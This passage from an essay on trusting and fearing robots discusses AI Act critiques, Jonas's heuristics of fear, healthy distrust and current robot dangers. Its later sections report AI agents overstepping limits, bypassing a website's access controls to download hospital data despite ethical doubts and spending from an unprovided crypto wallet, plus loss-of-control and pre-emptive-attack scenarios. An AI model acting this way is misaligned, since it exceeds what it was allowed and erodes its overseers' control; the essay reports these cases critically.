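Laux and colleagues make a different criticism, that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act confuses being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. The proposal bans systems whose risks are "unacceptable" and requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". In many cases, the developer that wants to sell the system would decide what is acceptable.

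People can reasonably accept something without thinking it reliable, as a dying patient may with a risky experimental treatment. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it, so a care company's judgement of its robot shouldn't be enough to convince the old woman.

Laux and colleagues also object to labelling a system trustworthy before anyone has used it. In their view, trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks, communication and accountability. Even outside inspectors may not be independent enough, because developers choose them and pay their fees. Some measures might also increase trust without improving anything. People tend to trust a system more if they know a human is involved in its decisions, even if that human has almost no influence on them.

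Their review covers AI in public institutions, and none of the experiments in it had participants from the EU, so it can't show whether the AI Act will make Europeans trust AI more or less. Their point about who judges the risk doesn't depend on those experiments.

Defenders of the law say it uses "trustworthy" in a special sense. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) argues that the legal idea has little to do with anyone's personal attitude and resembles the way societies build trust through institutions. Ho and Caals similarly describe the law as creating an "epistemic environment of trust", meaning a system of rules and authorities that lets people depend on AI without investigating it themselves. The law's requirements stand in for trustworthiness and vary with the risk. Where the usual requirements are inadequate, as in supervised trials of new systems, Ho and Caals expect regulators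 to learn and develop others.

This answers part of the criticism. People depend on institutions when they ride a lift or take a prescription drug, and few could check the safety of either. But the reply works only if the institutions would stop a dangerous product, which is doubtful where developers approve their own products.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) offers a more qualified defence, arguing that judgements about acceptable risk can help make AI trustworthy, provided the people making them have legitimacy. It rates the European Parliament's version of the proposal more highly, as that version was more open about weighing costs against benefits and about who was qualified to do so. For the lifting robot, this could mean that patients and nurses help decide how many falls are too many.

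*Beyond trustworthy AI*, a later critique, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the AI Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust. By O'Neill's standard this is an advantage, because a law that aimed to increase trust would reward anything that made people feel confident, including a pleasant voice.

### Robots that deserve trust

The strongest version of the claim is therefore that designers and governments should aim for robots that deserve trust in particular tasks, and should give people a way to tell which ones do. Kuipers's argument supports this aim, because cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner does its part. People also lose out when they refuse useful help, so the evidence that a robot deserves trust should be easy to find and understand. If machines ever have goals of their own, contracts may give both sides a reason to avoid conflict,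 but people would still need protection that doesn't depend on being useful to the machines.

A government with this aim couldn't measure its success by how many people say they trust robots. Suppose a campaign raised the share of people willing to use a safe lifting robot from 40% to 60%, and did the same for one with a slipping motor. Trust would have risen by half, but people would be no better at telling the two robots apart.

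## When is fear the better guide?

Someone who can't tell a safe robot from a dangerous one may do better to avoid both. Suppose half the lifting robots on sale fail once in 10,000 lifts, the other half fail once in 500, and they all look the same. By the earlier calculation, in which getting up was worth 1 to the old woman, each lift is worth about 0.9 with the safer kind and about −1 with the other. If she has to choose at random, a lift is worth about −0.05 on average, so she would be slightly better off being too frightened to use any of them.

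Her fear would still be wrong about half the robots. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, whatever effects the fear has. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a child's fear of monsters under the bed, which would be fitting if the monsters existed. The amount of fear must also match the danger. Slight nervousness fits a robot that drops someone once in 10,000 lifts, but terror doesn't.

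Fear can also be reasonable without being fitting. If the woman has good evidence that half the robots are dangerous and no way to tell which, she can reasonably fear the one in her bedroom, even if it is the safer kind.

Whether fear is useful is a separate matter. Ferguson mentions a scuba diver who panics. She may be in real danger, but panic makes it harder to reach the surface safely. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* makes the same distinction for anxiety, where prudence favours whichever emotions promote a person's well-being. Fit and usefulness can come apart in both directions:

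| | Her fear helps her | Her fear harms her |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is dangerous | She sends it away before a strap gives | She jerks in mid-lift and slips out of the sling |
| The robot is safe | She practises the emergency stop, and needs it years later when the motor has worn | She stays in bed and gets pressure sores |

A manufacturer who shows that fear is bad for patients has given a reason to calm them, but no reason to think that its robot is safe. Ferguson discusses a similar argument about anger, which the philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls the "counterproductivity critique". The critic accepts that the anger is fitting but wants people to drop it because it makes things worse. Those people can answer that it doesn't make things worse, that it serves a more important goal, or that its usefulness shouldn't automatically matter more than whether it is fitting. The second reply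 works well for fear of robots. If the woman refuses the robot and complains, she may lose a morning, but the manufacturer may repair the strap for everyone else.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, argued that people sometimes have a duty to be afraid. The book came out in German in 1979, and robots were not its main concern. Jonas worried most about the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet, which he considered harder to prevent than nuclear war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

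1. Modern technology lets people do irreversible harm on a scale that earlier moral thinkers never had to consider, including to people who aren't born yet.
2. People can't predict these effects nearly as well as they can cause them.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, or with what makes life human, because these aren't the gambler's to lose.
4. When forecasts about such a technology conflict, the bad forecast should therefore weigh more than the good one.
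5. People don't naturally fear for distant strangers, so they have to imagine the harm vividly enough to feel it.

Jonas called this method a "heuristics of fear". Ferguson points out that the Greek root of "heuristic" means "to discover", though the word can also refer to a quick rule for making decisions. People can discover what they value by imagining its loss. Someone who has never thought about privacy in her own bedroom may start to care about it once she pictures a stranger watching the robot's recordings.

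The fourth step departs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose a new kind of robot has a 99% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500. On average it brings a gain of 4.9, so a planner who goes by averages would build it. Jonas would forbid it if the loss were the permanent ruin of humanity, but his rule wouldn't apply to the bankruptcy of a robot company or to the woman's broken hip, however terrible that is for her. The rule might apply if a society handed its food supply, power and defence to machines it could no longer switch off.

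People can't feel fear on command, so a duty to feel it sounds odd. Ferguson answers with Aristotle's view that imagination is partly up to us. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can remember the near miss as she approaches it again, and before each lift a nurse could picture the sling slipping. On this reading, Jonas can demand that people try to imagine the danger, even if the feeling doesn't always follow.

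But doing without a technology can also be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, a policy rule that resembles Jonas's. He argues that because every option has risks, such a rule forbids them all, including doing nothing. Suppose that building robots to contain disease outbreaks carries a 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, while not building them carries a 2% chance. Each choice has a bad forecast, so a rule of always acting on the bad forecast would forbid both.

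Jonas's partial reply was that a leader may risk everything to prevent a terrible future, but never to reach a wonderful one. He thought most technological ventures aim to improve lives that are already tolerable. The outbreak robots might count as prevention, but a company could describe almost any robot as preventing a disaster, such as a collapse in care for old people.

Another reply is that people can usually reverse a decision not to build a robot. A society that delays can build it ten years later, but one that has lost control of its machines may not get a second chance. This is a good reason to delay when little is at stake in the meantime, but it doesn't help people who die waiting for a robot that could have saved them.

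A more modest version of the rule seems to avoid the objection. If only one option risks irreversible catastrophe, the bad forecast should count heavily against it. If both do, people should compare the probabilities, which in the example favors building the robots. People can't use fear to make that comparison, because both catastrophes are frightening and the feelings don't show how likely each one is.

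It is also hard to know afterwards whether a fear was justified. Jonas, in *The Heuristics of Fear*, hoped that people would believe his warnings and so prevent them from coming true. If people restrict a robot out of fear and nobody gets hurt, the result looks the same as if the robot had been harmless. Investigators could look for near misses, or compare places that heeded the warning with places that didn't. Without such evidence, someone who issues warnings can claim they worked whenever no harm occurs.

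### Distrust that is meant to last

Jonas wanted fear to be a "first word", followed by careful thought. Some recent researchers defend a more lasting wariness. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, toward a particular use of AI in a particular setting. This is broader than expecting failure or harm, because it includes the mere sense that something isn't right. They write about AI in general, but their argument also applies to robots.

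A health insurer might use software that estimates people's risk of illness, certified by independent agencies, to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer can reasonably distrust this even if the software works as designed, because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk. She might also object that no machine should make such a decision, and better software wouldn't remove either reason.

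Paaßen and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a risk comes from one's own decision and a danger comes from outside. A care company that chooses a robot takes a risk, while a patient who has no say faces a danger. For Luhmann, only people who take risks can trust, so it makes no sense to ask the patient for trust. That seems too strict, since children trust parents they never chose. But the distinction explains why a company's confidence in its robot is a poor reason for the patient to share that confidence.

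Distrust can also improve how people use a machine. Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that some distrust alongside trust can prevent both overtrust and needless avoidance. For example, a nurse with a vague worry about a robot might not use it at all, but one who distrusts it only around loose blankets can use it confidently the rest of the time. Paaßen and colleagues add that people who supervise AI have to expect it to fail sometimes, or they will never step in.

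In psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review, people in a distrustful state of mind did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine methods fail. But distrust also made people less likely to believe correct information.

One objection to healthy distrust is that it will keep useful machines idle. Paaßen and colleagues raise it themselves, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They reply that discrimination, surveillance and data theft by existing systems justify taking time to examine new ones. That is a good reason to inspect new systems, but it doesn't show how long the inspection should last. A delay that is sensible for an insurer's scoring system could be cruel to people who need a robot to get them out of bed.

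The more persuasive argument is that some people are better able to distrust than others. A doctor can doubt a computer's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience. Someone without that experience has less basis for doubt, and someone whose employer requires her to follow the system can't act on her doubts. So if each person has to rely on her own suspicion, the people with the least power are the worst protected.

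*Trust in AI* (2024) reports that people's distrust of AI often carries over from distrust of the companies and governments that use it. There is a good political argument that it should. A robot serves whoever controls its software, and that person's interests may conflict with those of the people it lifts, watches or guards. Those people can seldom inspect the robot, so they need courts, inspectors and a right to refuse that protect them even if the owner is dishonest. They should keep these protections even after the owner has behaved well for years. Judith Shklar defended free institutions in a similar spirit in "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989), starting from people's fear of cruelty by those who have power over them.

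A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Armed robots that always obeyed would remove that protection. The danger here is a robot that follows the wrong person's commands perfectly, whereas people usually fear one that ignores commands. Making the robot more reliable would therefore increase the danger.

The political argument doesn't require a general belief that others are exploitative, which research cited by Paaßen and colleagues links to conspiracy thinking. Critics can reply that suspicion spreads, but a bank audits honest cashiers along with dishonest ones, and few cashiers take the audit as an accusation. Citizens also have to trust someone, such as the inspectors, to be able to act on their distrust.

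### What there is to be afraid of now

Robots have killed people since at least 1979, when the arm of an industrial robot struck Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. Larry Layne, a workplace safety researcher for the US government, later counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance. That is fewer than two a year, out of about 5,000 workplace deaths annually. But few workers stood next to robots, so the low total doesn't show that doing so is safe. It is also weak evidence about robots in homes, where there are no fences and the people are frailer.

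Security flaws are a more recent concern. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. They found that it sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. An AI program they ran on the robot also prepared an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service. The lead author works for Alias Robotics, a robot security firm, which benefits when people worry about such flaws. But the findings don't depend on his motives, and he and his coauthors also call the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), which involved taking a G1 apart, likewise reports sophisticated protections alongside critical weaknesses.

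A security flaw in one robot can affect many. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a flaw in how Unitree's robots connect to Wi-Fi during set-up. An attacker within Bluetooth range could reportedly use it to take full control of a robot, which might then infect others nearby. The survey treats flaws in the G1 as relevant to Unitree's four-legged robots because the machines share much of their software.

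Such an attack could injure someone. *Not an Accident* (2026) cites earlier work on ransomware for industrial robots as evidence that compromised software can lead directly to unsafe movement. It also notes that researchers have paid little attention to the safety mechanisms particular to humanoids. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen, and flaws in one company's robots are weak evidence about another's.

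Large AI models increasingly drive robots, so their failures matter too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI took months to discover many of the cases.

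All the agents Forlini describes were software, so the cases don't show that any robot has behaved this way. OpenAI also cautions that its reports are individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The six cases published in September came to light during training or testing (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*), when developers are looking for problems.

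The cases still give some reason to worry about robots that run on similar models. An agent that treats an access control as an obstacle to its task might treat a locked door or a patient's "stop" the same way if it controlled a robot. Whether it could act this way depends on the rest of the robot, especially on whether the model could alter the separate controller that limits force and speed.

The most extreme fear is that AI will kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the possibility of human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings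 are getting louder*. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his estimate concerns systems that don't exist yet. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year. Such a figure is the judgement of someone who knows the technology well, since there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. That explanation is more plausible for a chief executive than for a researcher who resigns. The reporters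 also note that insiders see models the public doesn't. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classes the matter as a hazard, a plausible risk that has not yet caused harm.

These estimates are about AI in general, and most robots add almost nothing to the danger. Robots matter because they would let software act on the physical world without human help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) that nobody could recover from a loss of control once AIs ran enough data centres, factories and weapons. A factory that builds armed robots without human staff would be a step toward that point, but a robot that lifts an old woman out of bed would not. Jonas's rule therefore applies much more to the factory, even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high.

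### What fear costs

Fear can keep people away from machines that would help them, such as a very safe lifting robot. Ferguson lists other ways fear can go wrong, including paralysis, despair and stubborn denial of the danger. Jonas's reply is that fear is only a first step, but this leaves open how to get people to take the next one.

Fear also draws attention away from likely dangers and toward vivid ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. Similarly, a family might worry so much about a robot turning on its owner that they never check the strap that is fraying. Jonas recognized this problem, writing that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared". But his method makes the problem worse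 if people imagine only vivid dangers.

Public attention also does not always lead to action. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, people viewed Coxon's announcement more than 170 million times, but new American legislation before the end of the year still looked unlikely. Campaigners wanted a global treaty to pause the most advanced AI, and it was unclear whether public concern would lead to that or to anything else.

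Frightened people may also hand power to whoever promises to protect them. Jonas doubted that democracy was well suited to the dangers he foresaw, and accepted that people might temporarily have to give up some freedom to survive. The historian Richard Wolin accused him of flirting with "educational dictatorship". This is a serious problem for the political argument for distrust, because a government that frightens people about robots could use that fear to claim sole control of the most powerful ones.

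Finally, fear pushes people to dominate what they fear. This does not harm a machine without interests. But a future system with its own goals and some ability to resist might respond to the threat of deletion by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights is meant to reduce this danger. Humans have fought wars for similar reasons. Thucydides thought that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war between them inevitable.

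This is a fair argument against building systems that people could control only by threatening them, but a poor one for relaxing control over today's agents. The agent that took the hospital data was only trying to finish a research task, and tighter access controls would have stopped it.

### Caution without fear

Caution consists of actions, such as checking a strap, keeping a stop button within reach or trying a new robot in ten homes before selling it to ten thousand. People can do these things calmly. A calm nurse who follows a checklist protects a patient just as well as a nervous nurse who follows it, and probably has steadier hands.

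Paaßen and colleagues describe a similar idea from the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who recommends pausing before accepting or rejecting information and concentrating on whether it is accurate. Research suggests that this can help people deal with misinformation. But it helps less when they know little about the subject, which is often why they are asking a machine. For example, a patient who pauses to consider whether a lift is safe still needs to know what a badly fastened strap looks like.

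Jonas would doubt that caution can last without fear, because he thought that people act on moral reasons only when those reasons move them emotionally. Ferguson objects that this is a psychological claim for which Jonas offers no experimental evidence. Experience with safety rules suggests that Jonas is partly right. People often write such rules after an accident has frightened them, then start skipping steps once nothing has gone wrong for a while. But fear fades during that time too, so it can't be relied on to keep people following the rules. A care service would do better to require the strap check before every lift and have someone review the records.

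Fear is useful for noticing what a checklist leaves out. If a nurse feels uneasy about a patient-lifting robot that has passed every check, she may have heard a change in the motor that she can't yet describe, or she may just dislike its face. She should stop the lift and find out which it is.
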